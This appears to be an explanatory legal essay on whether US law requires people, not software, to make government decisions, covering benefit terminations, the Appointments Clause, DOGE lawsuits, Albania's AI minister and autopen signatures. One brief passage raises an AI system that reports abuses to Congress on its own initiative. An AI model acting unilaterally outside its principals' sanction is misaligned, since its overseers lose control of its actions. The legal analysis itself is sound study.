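# Legal requirements that certain government acts be performed by human officers

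## Why some government acts must be done by people

A human-decision requirement is a legal rule under which a government act is valid or lawful only if a human being performs, approves or decides it. A government act is anything an official or agency does that changes a person's legal position, such as granting a license, making an arrest or stopping a payment. These requirements appear in constitutions, statutes, agency regulations and presidential orders. In a jury trial, for example, the court cannot convict unless the jurors agree, and European Union law restricts decisions about people made by software alone. Many of these rules are older than any machine that could do the work, so their drafters had little reason to include the word "human." Their exact wording has begun to matter because software can now read a case file, weigh the evidence and draft a reasoned decision. Some of these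 rules require a person to think through the decision, while others require only a name on a form.

### The ending of a disability benefit

The United States pays a monthly benefit to workers whose physical or mental impairments keep them from any substantial paid work. Officials must review most cases at least every three years, and the payments stop if they conclude that the person has recovered enough to work.

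The statute, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *Disability Determinations*, gives the power to make that decision to a State agency where the State has volunteered for the work, and otherwise to the Commissioner of Social Security, who heads the federal agency that runs the program. A State agency is an office, so this grant of power by itself names no human being. The Commissioner is a person but cannot read every file. The U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, therefore allows the Commissioner to delegate, or hand over, decisions to "officers and employees" of the agency, whose acts then have the same force as the Commissioner's own. Lawyers call it subdelegation when an official or agency passes on a power received from a statute.

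In everyday use, an "officer" is a person who holds a public post with legal powers. The constitutional meaning is narrower. An officer of the United States holds a continuing federal position, exercises significant authority (the courts' term for powers such as making rules, enforcing law and presiding over formal hearings) and must be appointed as the Constitution's Appointments Clause prescribes. Whether such an officer must be human is not as clear as it may seem.

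Signature rules do less than one might expect to require that a person act. The Social Security Administration's regulation *Making disability determinations* requires decisions to be certified on federal forms, but it also places this duty on the State agency rather than on an individual officer.

The same regulation assigns the judgment in ordinary cases to two people, a disability examiner and a medical or psychological consultant. An examiner may decide alone if there is no medical evidence to evaluate and the beneficiary refuses an examination without good reason. Another exception, set to expire on December 28, 2018, let an examiner act alone on fast-tracked claims, but only to grant them in full. Under the statute, nobody may make the initial decision until the Commissioner has made "every reasonable effort" to have a qualified physician, psychiatrist or psychologist complete the medical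 part of the review. Presumably a case can go ahead without the doctor if that effort fails.

The examiner and consultant's decision is hard to reduce to a checklist. Under the Social Security Administration's *How we will determine whether your disability continues or ends*, to end a person's benefits they must usually find that the impairment has become less severe, that the improvement has increased the person's capacity to work, and that the person can do substantial work now. In one of the regulation's examples, a person with poor circulation and swollen legs has a vein operation and loses 26 pounds. The condition has clearly improved, but the benefit continues because the person can sit for six hours and stand or walk only occasionally, just as before the operation.

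A beneficiary who disagrees with a decision can ask for reconsideration. The Social Security Administration's *Disability hearing* reserves the hearing at that stage for an experienced examiner who had no part in the decision under appeal. The beneficiary can then have a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who takes evidence and issues decisions. The agency's internal manual, in the Social Security Administration's *Hearing Operation* (2017), traces the judge's authority to a delegation from the Commissioner. After the agency's final decision, the beneficiary can go to a federal court. Much of this review happens only if the beneficiary appeals. The statute requires federal review of at least half of the State decisions that grant benefits on new applications, but it sets no such quota for decisions that end benefits.

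Several people in this chain occupy a human veto point, which is a step in a government process that cannot go forward if a particular person or group refuses. The medical consultant occupies one in ordinary cases, because the regulation calls for the consultant and the examiner together. The power to refuse belongs more to the post than to the person who fills it. A supervisor can usually reassign the file, so a single objector mostly causes delay, and it takes many objectors to stop the work.

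Suppose a State agency buys software that reads medical files and predicts which benefit recipients have recovered. If an examiner is meant to weigh the prediction before deciding, the software provides decision support. If the agency sends a letter ending someone's benefit without meaningful human involvement in that person's case, the result is an automated decision. Cases between these two are harder to classify, such as when an examiner approves hundreds of predictions without opening the files. This is nominally decision support but in substance rubber-stamping, which means formally approving something without examining it.

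The rules in this example differ in legal rank. A constitution ranks highest, and in the United States amending it takes both Congress and the states. Next come statutes, which only a legislature can change. Agencies issue regulations under powers granted by statute and can rewrite them, usually after publishing a proposal and taking comments. Executive directives, such as presidential orders and memoranda from the White House budget office, bind agencies but rank lowest, and a new president can withdraw them in a day. Where two rules conflict, the higher one prevails. The statute requires a doctor to review a disability case, but only the regulation requires pairing an examiner with a consultant. Rules about government AI have mostly been executive directives. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) recounts that President Trump's first action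 on AI after returning to office revoked President Biden's 2023 order. Later budget-office memoranda nevertheless kept much of the administrative structure.

### Staff who can refuse

One reason to want a person to perform these acts is that people may catch errors. Another is that a beneficiary may feel entitled to a hearing from a human. A third, which has little to do with any single case, is that governments act through staff, and staff can refuse, leak or delay.

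In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argued that this dependence on officials has limited American presidents more than constitutional law has. A president cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Career officials can delay a directive, misread it, quietly resist it, or not know what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted this trouble for Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to obedience: "Poor Ike—it won't be a bit like the Army."

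Rozenshtein worries that AI removes the limit. In the scenario the lecture describes, an agency could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check memos, agendas and recommendations against the president's likely preferences. A president has attention for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could produce a presidential position on wetlands permits or organic labels, and officials could keep it accurate by checking a sample of its answers with the president. Rozenshtein calls this a "cognitive proxy." The lecture also cites a small precedent from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email about resignation. Meta could not refuse this use because anyone can run Llama.

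*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of legal scholars in Lawfare, gives a fuller account of why staff resist. Employees are protected from punishment at work if they refuse to break the law, and they may be prosecuted under a later president if they break it. They also have their own moral and political commitments. AI systems would by default have none of these reasons to resist, and their makers would build them to keep government secrets. The agenda lists scandals that became public because employees spoke up, including the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib.

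Those cases are better evidence that human staff will leak abuses than that they will refuse to commit them. People carried out the abuses at My Lai and Abu Ghraib, and human staff helped mainly by exposing them afterwards. The list also includes only successes, since nobody can count the orders that staff obeyed and kept quiet about.

The phrase "by default" also matters, because engineers could in principle build a system that declines unlawful orders. The agenda raises the possibility of AI that reports abuses to Congress on its own. Rozenshtein mentions such "law-following" designs but notes that nobody has settled how to train a model in what following the law means. The executive would also often choose and configure the system meant to restrain it, which it does not do with an employee's conscience.

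The number of available staff also limits what government can do. The disability statute lets the Commissioner relax the three-year review cycle in a State, taking into account the backlog and the size of the State agency's staff. A shortage of examiners therefore means fewer reviews and fewer terminations of benefits. Rozenshtein makes the same point about law enforcement generally, observing that Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would pursue only serious violations. If software made it possible to pursue every violation, the law would become harsher without any change in its text.

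There is also a serious case against friction, because it can block good policies as well as bad ones. An examiner who refuses to end benefits for someone who has plainly recovered is blocking a lawful act, and so is an office that delays a new safety rule because it dislikes the minister or president who ordered it. Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) repeats the familiar complaint that the federal bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, and notes that voters agreed. Voters elect the president but not the staff, and the Supreme Court has relied on that fact in extending presidents' control over the executive branch. Rozenshtein thinks this is a poor argument but follows it to its conclusion that, if the president alone speaks for the whole nation, software that carries presidential preferences into every decision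 looks like the most complete form of democratic accountability. Lawfare's agenda concedes that reasonable people disagree about friction and that a president better able to carry out a program brings real benefits. People waiting for benefits also gain nothing from a slow office, and software that treats identical cases identically would remove some of the arbitrariness of human officials.

One argument for requiring human officers is that they can refuse to act, but its strength depends on what they can refuse. Civil servants who quietly withhold resources from a lawful program undermine the result of an election. An official who declines to sign one order because it is illegal or the evidence is missing does something much narrower, and the existing protection for employees who refuse to break the law reflects this difference. The argument is strongest for acts that are coercive or hard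 to undo, and where officials refuse openly at a step the law provides for that purpose. It gives much less support to keeping people in every clerical job that software could do.

### How far agencies already use AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, publishes a yearly inventory of federal uses of AI. The latest, for 2025, has 3,611 entries, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GovExec reported a 105 percent rise from 1,757 a year earlier, while Brookings, starting from a larger total for 2024, put the increase at 69 percent. Neither figure is a clean measure of growth, because NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, which the agency attributed to changes in reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

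The inventory also undercounts AI use because it omits the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and whatever DOGE deployed. In addition, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies declare many off-the-shelf commercial products, including the chatbots that office staff use every day, on a single form instead of one by one. OMB official Eric Ueland said in 2026 that more than three quarters of the main federal agencies had reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more. On the other hand, nearly 60 percent of the listed uses whose stage is known had not gone beyond a pilot.

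Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, meaning that the AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with serious consequences. This test is close to the distinction between an automated decision and decision support, and each agency applies it to its own systems. Another 110 uses looked high-impact at first, but agencies decided that they were not, often on the grounds that the AI was not the principal basis for anything. Brookings matched entries across years and found 32 that had lost the stricter label since 2024, including nine law-enforcement tools at the Justice Department. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether software is the principal basis, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in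 operation lack some of the risk information that OMB requires.

The Social Security Administration uses AI to support service delivery and benefits processing in 17 of its listed uses, about half the total. The inventory also includes early forms of what Rozenshtein describes. The Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, uses two tools to find job descriptions and grants that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programs. This search would once have required many employees willing to do it. Ueland has suggested using AI more widely to keep government management in line with "presidential intent."

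### Four questions

The answers to four questions determine whether a legal rule can keep a person in a position to refuse a job that software could do.

The disability statute gives its central power to a State agency, which remains the same legal body however few people work in it. The duty to seek a physician's review comes much closer to requiring a human.

A requirement that a human perform an act may require the person to exercise judgment or only to complete a formality. A person can certify a decision on the correct form in seconds without thinking about it, but deciding whether an operation on someone's veins has made them able to work takes time and thought, unless the consultant simply adopts the software's answer.

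If officials break the rule, a court may cancel the act, send it back for somebody to do properly, or decide that the lapse made no difference. Some rules give nobody the right to sue. A beneficiary who is refused money and never appeals goes without it, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

The Commissioner could propose a regulation that lets an examiner end benefits without a medical consultant. Only Congress could remove the statutory right to a hearing, and even if it did, a court might hold that the Constitution requires one.

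## Whether an officer of the United States must be a human being

The Appointments Clause, in Article II of the US Constitution, governs the appointment of people who exercise the federal government's more significant powers. The President nominates candidates and, "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate, shall appoint" ambassadors, Supreme Court justices and "all other Officers of the United States" whose offices are established by law. Congress may let the President, a court or the head of a department appoint "inferior Officers" without the Senate's consent. The Clause does not say that officers must be human, presumably because no other kind of appointee existed in 1787.

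A simple argument would turn the Constitution's rules on officers into a requirement that humans make certain decisions. Only officers may exercise significant authority. An officer is a person whom the President, a court or a department head has appointed and who holds a commission. Software is not a person and cannot hold a commission, so it may not exercise significant authority. If the argument works, humans must perform every government act that involves significant authority, and Congress could not change that by statute.

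### Which posts are offices

An officer must hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority. This two-part test comes from a line of Supreme Court cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) traces those cases.

The phrase "significant authority" comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a challenge to the Federal Election Commission, which included commissioners chosen by members of Congress. The Court let the commission continue gathering and publishing information about elections, since a congressional committee could do the same. But it held that only properly appointed officers could write rules, issue advisory opinions, decide which candidates qualified for public money, and sue violators.

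*Freytag v. Commissioner* (1991) applied the test to special trial judges of the Tax Court, and *Lucia v. SEC* (2018) applied it to administrative law judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Both groups worked outside the ordinary courts and held permanent posts with duties and pay set by statute. They took testimony, ruled on evidence and could enforce orders to hand over documents. The SEC could review its judges' rulings, but the Court held that an officer need not have the final word. It also noted that a ruling took effect if the SEC declined to review it.

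Some powerful people do not meet the test for an officer because their work is occasional. In 1879 the Court held that a surgeon who examined pensioners when the Commissioner of Pensions called on him was not an officer, and in 1890 it held the same of a merchant brought in to value particular imported goods. A federal appeals court went further in 2025, reasoning that certain Homeland Security officials who issue deportation orders hold no continuing position established by law, partly because no statute sets their duties or pay. Under that reasoning, the government can order someone deported without an officer signing the order.

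Officers are either principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, who need Senate confirmation, or inferior officers, who work under a principal officer's supervision. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Court classed military appeal judges as inferior officers because a Senate-confirmed official could remove them from the bench and a higher court could review their rulings. *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges who could reconsider an issued patent without review by a superior. The Court held that this was a principal officer's power, but the Secretary of Commerce had appointed the judges without Senate confirmation. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Court found that members of a health task force, whose recommendations determine which preventive services insurers must cover free of charge, were inferior officers because the health secretary could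 dismiss them at will and block their recommendations.

In both of the last two cases the Court added that the superior "need not review every decision." A power to intervene is enough, even if rarely used. But this reasoning may not extend to a machine that makes a million decisions a year under one Secretary, because the patent judges and the task force members had all been through some form of appointment. The Secretary's supervision determined which form they needed, and nobody suggested that it could replace an appointment.

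### Evidence that officers are people

The Constitution's other references to officers make little sense unless officers are people. The President "shall Commission all the Officers of the United States." They must swear an oath, Congress can impeach and remove them, and courts can then try them for crimes. Article I bars any "Person holding any Office" under the United States from sitting in Congress.

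Statutes also suggest that an officer must be a human being. Title 5 of the U.S. Code, which governs federal employment, defines an officer as a judge or an "individual" who meets certain conditions, including appointment by the President, a court or an agency head. In 2022 a federal appeals court read "individual" in the Patent Act to mean a human being, and therefore held that an AI system could not be an inventor. Executive-branch lawyers and judges also refer to officers as "individuals". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on law, concluded in *The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) that "individuals" must go through appointment if they meet both parts of the Supreme Court's test. Judge Tanya Chutkan of the US District Court for the District of Columbia opened her ruling in *State of New Mexico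 v. Musk* (2025) by explaining that Congress creates offices and the President appoints "individuals" to fill them.

Of these writers, only the patent court was thinking about machines. The others used "individual" to distinguish officials from employees or public posts from private ones. A statutory definition also cannot settle what the Constitution means, and Congress could rewrite Title 5. The Clause's purpose is better evidence. The Court has explained that the Clause makes the President accountable for a bad choice and the Senate accountable for approving one, and that it encourages care in picking people of good character. People could perhaps blame a President for choosing bad software, but the software could not be dismissed in disgrace, impeached or jailed.

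The claim that software cannot be an officer is probably right, although no court appears to have had to decide it. But the claim proves less than it seems to, because the Appointments Clause regulates appointments and may not apply to software that nobody tries to appoint.

### Power without an office

Under the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, a person must be appointed as an officer only if they both exercise significant authority and hold a continuing federal position. A program has no tenure or salary, and agencies seldom create a post for one. Read literally, the opinion would therefore let a program make any decision.

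The same office has given reasons not to read it that way. In a 2007 opinion, it rejected the idea that Congress could hire a contractor to run the Justice Department and then argue that there was no "office" of Attorney General to fill. The 2025 opinion adds that Congress could not avoid the Clause by making an old office expire and renew itself, and that it matters whether officers have historically done the job. If the duties define the office, giving the Attorney General's work to a program would leave the office vacant rather than abolish it. For private bodies, though, the 2025 opinion applies a different rule, the private nondelegation doctrine, which lets them take part in government under an agency's supervision.

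Courts are now considering a version of this question that involves a human being rather than a machine. In January 2025 President Trump set up DOGE by executive order, with Elon Musk as its public face. Several states and a group of nonprofits sued, alleging that Musk was ordering agencies to cancel grants, dismiss staff and close offices. They argued that he was exercising the power of a principal officer without Senate confirmation. The administration has maintained that he was not DOGE's formal administrator, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Face Claims of Musk Power Overreach as Trump Adviser* (2026). Its main legal defense was that the Appointments Clause did not apply to Musk because he held no office that any law had created.

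Chutkan rejected this defense in May 2025 and again on March 23, 2026, in a second opinion from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, also titled *State of New Mexico v. Musk*. She called it an "extraordinary argument" because it would exempt anyone whose office was unlawfully created and whose power was unlawfully seized. In her view, courts have more reason to apply the Clause when a President invents a powerful office and fills it alone. She also held that Musk's departure did not end the case, because the claim could continue against any successor.

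The courts are far from a final answer. The states dropped their suit in December 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *DOGE Musk Appointment/authority*, leaving the nonprofits as plaintiffs. Chutkan dismissed two of their four claims but kept the one under the Appointments Clause and another that DOGE acted without any legal authority. At that stage she had to accept the complaint's allegations as true. In a separate Maryland case over the closing of the US Agency for International Development, a judge found in 2025 that the plaintiffs would probably win on at least one of Musk's alleged decisions, but an appeals court suspended the resulting order. The Maryland court has since refused to shield Musk from questioning under oath, according to Democracy Defenders Fund's *Judge Clears Way for Musk Deposition Over Dismantling of USAID* (2026). The Supreme Court agreed in October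 2026 to hear a DOGE case, but CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE* (2026) describes a dispute over records rather than appointments.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether exercising significant authority outside any established office violates the Appointments Clause. Justice Clarence Thomas has argued that it does. If the Court adopted that view, the government could not defend a computer program that issues binding orders by arguing that the program holds no office.

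### Deputies and tools

The government's better defense is that the software acts for someone who holds an office. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that employees who "merely assist or act as the agents of superior officers" need no constitutional appointment, citing federal agents and the lawyers who conduct ordinary litigation as examples.

Gelblum (2024), a lawyer at the Federal Reserve, argues more broadly in *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices* that people who use an officer's delegated power are not officers, even when that power is significant. A 1789 statute let customs collectors appoint deputies to perform all their functions, and Congress did not treat those deputies as officers. In the 1920s the Supreme Court said that a deputy marshal was not an officer, while admitting that the job involved great responsibility and discretion. Gelblum's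 conditions are that a statute gives the power to an existing office, a statute permits the delegation, and a properly appointed officer currently holds the office. The delegate's authority therefore ends when the office becomes vacant.

As Gelblum acknowledges, most of the recent appellate courts and scholars to consider the point have assumed the opposite. In 2019, for example, a federal appeals court treated a special counsel who worked under powers delegated by the Attorney General as an inferior officer. If Gelblum is right, his theory could be extended to software, though he does not discuss it. The old law tolerated deputies because the officer answered for what they did. Samuel Johnson's dictionary defined a deputy as someone whose misconduct could make the officer lose the office. An officer could answer for a program's mistakes in the same way, but every deputy in Gelblum's history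 was a person, and the officer's liability was in addition to the deputy's own.

Software is easier to describe as a tool when its work is purely advisory or ministerial, meaning that the work follows fixed criteria and leaves no room for judgment. Such work generally falls short of significant authority. In *Andrade v. Regnery* (1987), a federal appeals court held that an unappointed staffer could plan and carry out a round of layoffs, provided that an appointed official had final authority over it. Decision-support software therefore raises no problem under the Appointments Clause if an officer makes the final decision.

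Who made the decision can be a question of fact, though. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The acting chair formally cancelled them on information from subordinates, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) reports that two DOGE employees had described using ChatGPT to choose what to cut. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026), a federal judge in New York, held the cancellations unlawful on free speech and equal protection grounds, and because DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority" over the grants when no statute gave them any. Congress had put the chair, whom the Senate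 confirms, in charge of grants.

McMahon did not rule under the Appointments Clause, and based this part of the ruling on the employees' lack of authority rather than their use of a chatbot. But the chair's formal act did not make the cancellations valid once the evidence showed that others had made the choice. A court could reason the same way about an official who relayed a model's choices.

### An enforcement system and a cabinet seat

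Suppose the Labor Department runs a program that reads payroll records, finds underpaid workers, sets a fine and mails the demand in the Secretary's name. If the Secretary has fixed the formula and the program only does the arithmetic, it is a tool. If the program instead decides which employers to pursue and judges whether each one broke the law on purpose, it is exercising enforcement power, which *Buckley* reserved for officers when the power is significant.

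The government would argue that the program is the Secretary's agent and that the Secretary can cancel any fine. *Andrade* supports this argument because final authority stays with an appointed official. The argument is weakest for a fine that becomes final because nobody reviewed it, which resembles the SEC judges' rulings in *Lucia*. I suspect the system would survive if the Secretary had approved its standards and appointed officials decided contested cases, but would be at serious risk if its own judgments were final in practice. A resignation would also make it vulnerable, because on Gelblum's theory the program would have to stop until someone lawfully took over the post.

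Even the lawful version removes most of the people who could have refused, such as inspectors and lawyers who might have declined to pursue a baseless case. The Secretary can still refuse, but this is a very weak check because the President chose the Secretary and can usually dismiss one who refuses.

DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, raises the other hard case in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, a reply to Rozenshtein. He expects presidents to rely on a central AI model fed by specialized agents, perhaps one each for State, Defense and Treasury. He asks what would happen if a President "actually or effectively" replaced cabinet members with such agents, and whether the agents would count as officers, but he leaves the question open.

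Replacing a cabinet secretary with a software agent looks unconstitutional. A secretary is a principal officer, so the President would have to nominate the software and the Senate would have to confirm it, and the textual evidence suggests that neither can be done. Leaving the seat empty while the agent runs the department also looks unconstitutional, because the 2007 opinion's objection to a contractor running the Justice Department would apply with little change. The agent would also fail Gelblum's test, because it would use the power of a post that no officer held.

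Replacing an officer in practice, while a human still holds the office, is much harder to stop. If a confirmed Secretary signs whatever the Treasury's AI agent recommends, an appointed official still has final authority but uses it badly. The Appointments Clause ensures that the Senate has considered the Secretary, but it does not require the Secretary to think about the agent's recommendations. Judge Chutkan's reasoning would help challengers only if they could show that the agent, or the President through it, was giving orders that the Secretary had no real freedom to reject. The Secretary's power to refuse is some protection, but a President who wanted an obedient department would presumably nominate someone who would not use it.

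### Albania's AI minister

Albania has come closest to testing the formal version. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. But President Bajram Begaj's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so the legal power stayed with an elected human.

Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of the decrees, arguing that the government had invented a ministerial structure with no basis in law. A majority of the court rejected the request on October 8, 2026. Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026) reports that the court found the lawmakers lacked standing for a dispute between branches of government and that the case involved no office-holder whose eligibility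 or appointment it could review. The decree provisions also set no general rule that the court could strike down. They did not create a new ministry either, as Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reported when the court published its full decision in November.

The challengers lost, but the court's reasoning limits what Diella can do. The judges held that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026). Diella can keep the title of minister because it carries no power. If Diella awarded a contract in its own right, a losing bidder could cite the ruling. The absence of a real office-holder also kept the case from being a review of an appointment, much as the US government hoped the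 absence of an office would protect Musk. A court can review such an arrangement only through a particular decision, and someone harmed by that decision has to bring the case.

### What a court can do about a violation

The usual remedy for an individual is a new hearing. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a Coast Guard member whose appeal had gone before two improperly appointed judges won a hearing before a proper panel. Lucia, an investment adviser, also won a new hearing, and the Court required a different judge because the first had already decided the case and could not be expected to consider it afresh. The person has to object in time, but in 2021 the Court let people denied Social Security benefits raise the objection for the first time in federal court. If software had made the decision, this remedy would give the objector a new decision by a properly appointed human, but it would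 not help people who never objected.

Courts can also remove the part of a statute that causes the problem, a remedy called severance. In *Arthrex* the Court disabled a provision that stopped the Patent Office's director from reviewing the patent judges' decisions. It then sent the case to the acting director to decide whether to rehear it, without ordering a new panel. For an automated system, severance might restore a human officer's power to step in and leave the rest of the system running.

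Courts sometimes let an improper official's past acts stand. In *Buckley*, the Supreme Court accepted the election commission's earlier acts as valid and gave Congress 30 days to fix the commission. Agencies can also ratify, meaning that a proper official approves afterwards what an improper one did. Many agencies ratified their judges' appointments after *Lucia*, and an appeals court accepted a new consumer-protection chief's ratification of an earlier demand for information. A Secretary could try to ratify a year of automated fines with one signature. If courts allowed it, this would cure the legal defect even if nobody had read a file.

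A judge facing a million automated decisions would be tempted to let them stand. The de facto officer doctrine protects an official's past acts to prevent the chaos of reopening them all. But it covers acts by "a person acting under the color of official title," and a challenger could fairly argue that a program is not a person and never had a title.

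## Oaths and signatures

Oaths and signatures provide only limited assurance that humans make government decisions, although both appear to require a person. Officials take an oath when they enter office, and software cannot do so in any sense that courts now recognize, but an oath rarely governs a particular decision. Most government decisions, from permits to indictments, carry signatures, which machines can supply.

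### What an oath does

An oath is a solemn promise or statement of fact that exposes the speaker to punishment or disgrace if it proves false. Article VI of the US Constitution requires members of Congress, state legislators, and all federal and state executive and judicial officers to swear or affirm that they will support the Constitution. Because they may affirm instead of swearing, and the same article bans religious tests for federal office, the oath does not depend on a belief in God. Article II gives the President a separate oath to execute the office faithfully and to "preserve, protect and defend the Constitution." Title 5 of the U.S. Code requires a similar oath from every other "individual" appointed to an office in the civil service or the armed forces, and agencies also administer it to ordinary employees. Those who take it declare that they accept the obligation "freely, without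 any mental reservation or purpose of evasion."

Breaking an oath of office is seldom a crime in itself, although the Fourteenth Amendment bars from office people who swore to support the Constitution and then took part in an insurrection. The oath matters more as a ground for refusing illegal orders, because federal employees swear loyalty to the Constitution, not to the President. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), which established the courts' power to strike down federal statutes, Chief Justice John Marshall called it immoral to make judges swear to support the Constitution and then use them to violate it. An official who declines to sign an illegal order can make the same argument.

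The Fourth Amendment forbids warrants without probable cause "supported by Oath or affirmation." A police officer applying for a warrant swears to facts the police know, not to future conduct, and knowingly lying under this oath is perjury. Since *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant can also invalidate the warrant by proving that the officer lied, or recklessly ignored the truth, about something essential to it.

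### Whether software can swear

A program can print the words of an oath, but the federal rules of evidence require a witness's oath to take a form that impresses the duty to tell the truth on the witness's "conscience." Perjury means swearing to something one does not believe, and it is punishable by a fine or prison. Software could not be fined or imprisoned, even if a future system had beliefs and a conscience.

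A corporation, like a program, has no conscience. The old English courts of equity let corporations answer lawsuits under seal because they could not swear. Under today's federal rules, an officer or agent answers the other side's written questions under oath on the corporation's behalf. The law could likewise have a human swear on behalf of a program.

Training a model to refuse unlawful orders may not replace an oath, because the executive would often configure the model and could retrain it to comply without breaking a promise. Training does have an advantage, since an agency can test a model on thousands of unlawful orders before using it, and no agency tests its recruits that way.

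An official who swears to discharge an office faithfully must choose and supervise software honestly, but the oath covers only the official's own conduct. Oaths supporting warrants cover even less, because the Supreme Court has long let officers rely on what colleagues tell them. An officer could truthfully swear that a program had linked a man's phone to a burglary and that its past matches had usually been right, even if this match was wrong. In *Franks*, the Court considered only the honesty of the person who swears, not that of private informants, and a judge might treat a vendor's program like an informant.

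Sworn statements can also be unreliable when people sign them in bulk. In 2010 it emerged that American bank employees had been signing thousands of foreclosure affidavits a month, claiming personal knowledge of loan files they had never opened. The practice became known as robo-signing.

### Signing and deciding

A signature can be evidence that a person made a decision, and it can also be the act that gives the decision legal force. In most places, for example, an unsigned will does not transfer a house, even if the dead owner's letters leave no doubt about who should have it. In *Gardner v. Collector* (1867), the Supreme Court attributed both functions to the President's signature on a bill, calling it "the evidence of his approval" and saying that the bill becomes law when he signs it.

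The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), a legal opinion for George W. Bush's White House, is the fullest official analysis of whether a machine may write that signature. It concerned the autopen, which reproduces a person's signature with a real pen. A President who approves a bill while away from Washington might want it to take effect at once, for instance to prevent a government shutdown.

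The Office began with the word "sign" in Article I, which provides that if the President approves a bill "he shall sign it." The drafting records do not explain the term, so the Office looked at how courts of the period used it and found that they let a person sign through someone else. In 1701 an English court ruled that a man could authorize another person to write his name on a bill of exchange, a forerunner of the check, with the same effect as writing it himself. Missouri's highest court applied the principle to lawmaking in 1908, after Kansas City's mayor had his secretary sign an ordinance under a charter worded much like Article I.

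The Justice Department had followed the same principle for almost two centuries. In 1824 Attorney General William Wirt let a Treasury Secretary sign with a stamp after illness disabled his hand. In 1917 the Department accepted an engraved signature on farm loan bonds, provided it was the responsible commissioner's "own conscious and deliberate act." From 1926 it allowed printed copies of the President's signature on postmasters' commissions.

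The Office accepted that the President cannot delegate the decision to approve a bill, which an attorney general in 1855 had compared to a senator's vote. But it reasoned that because the common law usually let people delegate both deciding and signing, it must also let them delegate only the signing. An aide who runs the autopen on the President's specific instruction performs a ministerial act, though an aide could not make a bill law by signing it in the aide's own name.

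Neighboring clauses supplied another argument that the President need not sign bills with his own hand. Article I also requires Congress to present bills to the President, and the President to return the ones he rejects. Clerks and messengers have long carried the papers for both. If signing alone required the President's own hand, a President abroad could veto a bill through a messenger but could not approve one.

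### The case for signing in person

The opinion contains much of the evidence against its own conclusion. Every President up to then had signed bills by hand. William Rehnquist and Antonin Scalia, who both ran the Office before joining the Supreme Court, had advised that bills might be an exception to the general rule that others may write the President's name. At least twice, officials flew a bill abroad for the President to sign, once to China and once to Turkey. The Office replied that before fax and email a President could hardly study a bill without having the document, so Presidents had followed the custom only for practical reasons.

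The argument that the President must at least be present is harder to answer. Courts let an agent sign for an absent person because the agent held delegated authority, but the President cannot delegate the authority to approve a bill. Without delegated authority, someone else could write the signer's name only in the signer's presence. Kansas City's mayor was present when his secretary signed for him, and Wirt told the Treasury Secretary to apply the stamp himself or watch someone do it. The Office answered that presence was a way to give the signer control, and that a specific instruction does the same.

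That answer is reasonable about control but weaker about proof. As a North Carolina court observed in 1848, someone who watches the signing knows which document was signed. An official who telephones an instruction has to trust the aide to sign the right one.

No court appears to have settled the point. When President Obama planned to have a bill signed for him while he was abroad in 2011, a law professor writing in The Volokh Conspiracy's *What Does "Sign" Mean?* found the opinion persuasive. He added that the answer hardly mattered, because a bill becomes law after ten days, Sundays excepted, unless the President returns it or Congress adjourns. A President therefore seldom blocks a bill just by not signing it, and the human decision that matters for a veto is whether to return it.

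### The dispute over President Biden's autopen

Unlike a bill, a pardon cannot take effect just because the President has not acted within ten days. Shortly before leaving office in January 2025, President Biden pardoned several people whom Donald Trump had threatened to investigate or jail, including members of the House committee on the January 6 attack. In March, Trump declared those pardons void because an autopen had signed them. He also alleged, without evidence, that Biden had never approved them, according to Axios' *Trump says autopen use makes Biden's pardons for Jan. 6 panel "VOID"*. The allegation about approval was much more serious, because a pardon is invalid if the President did not grant it.

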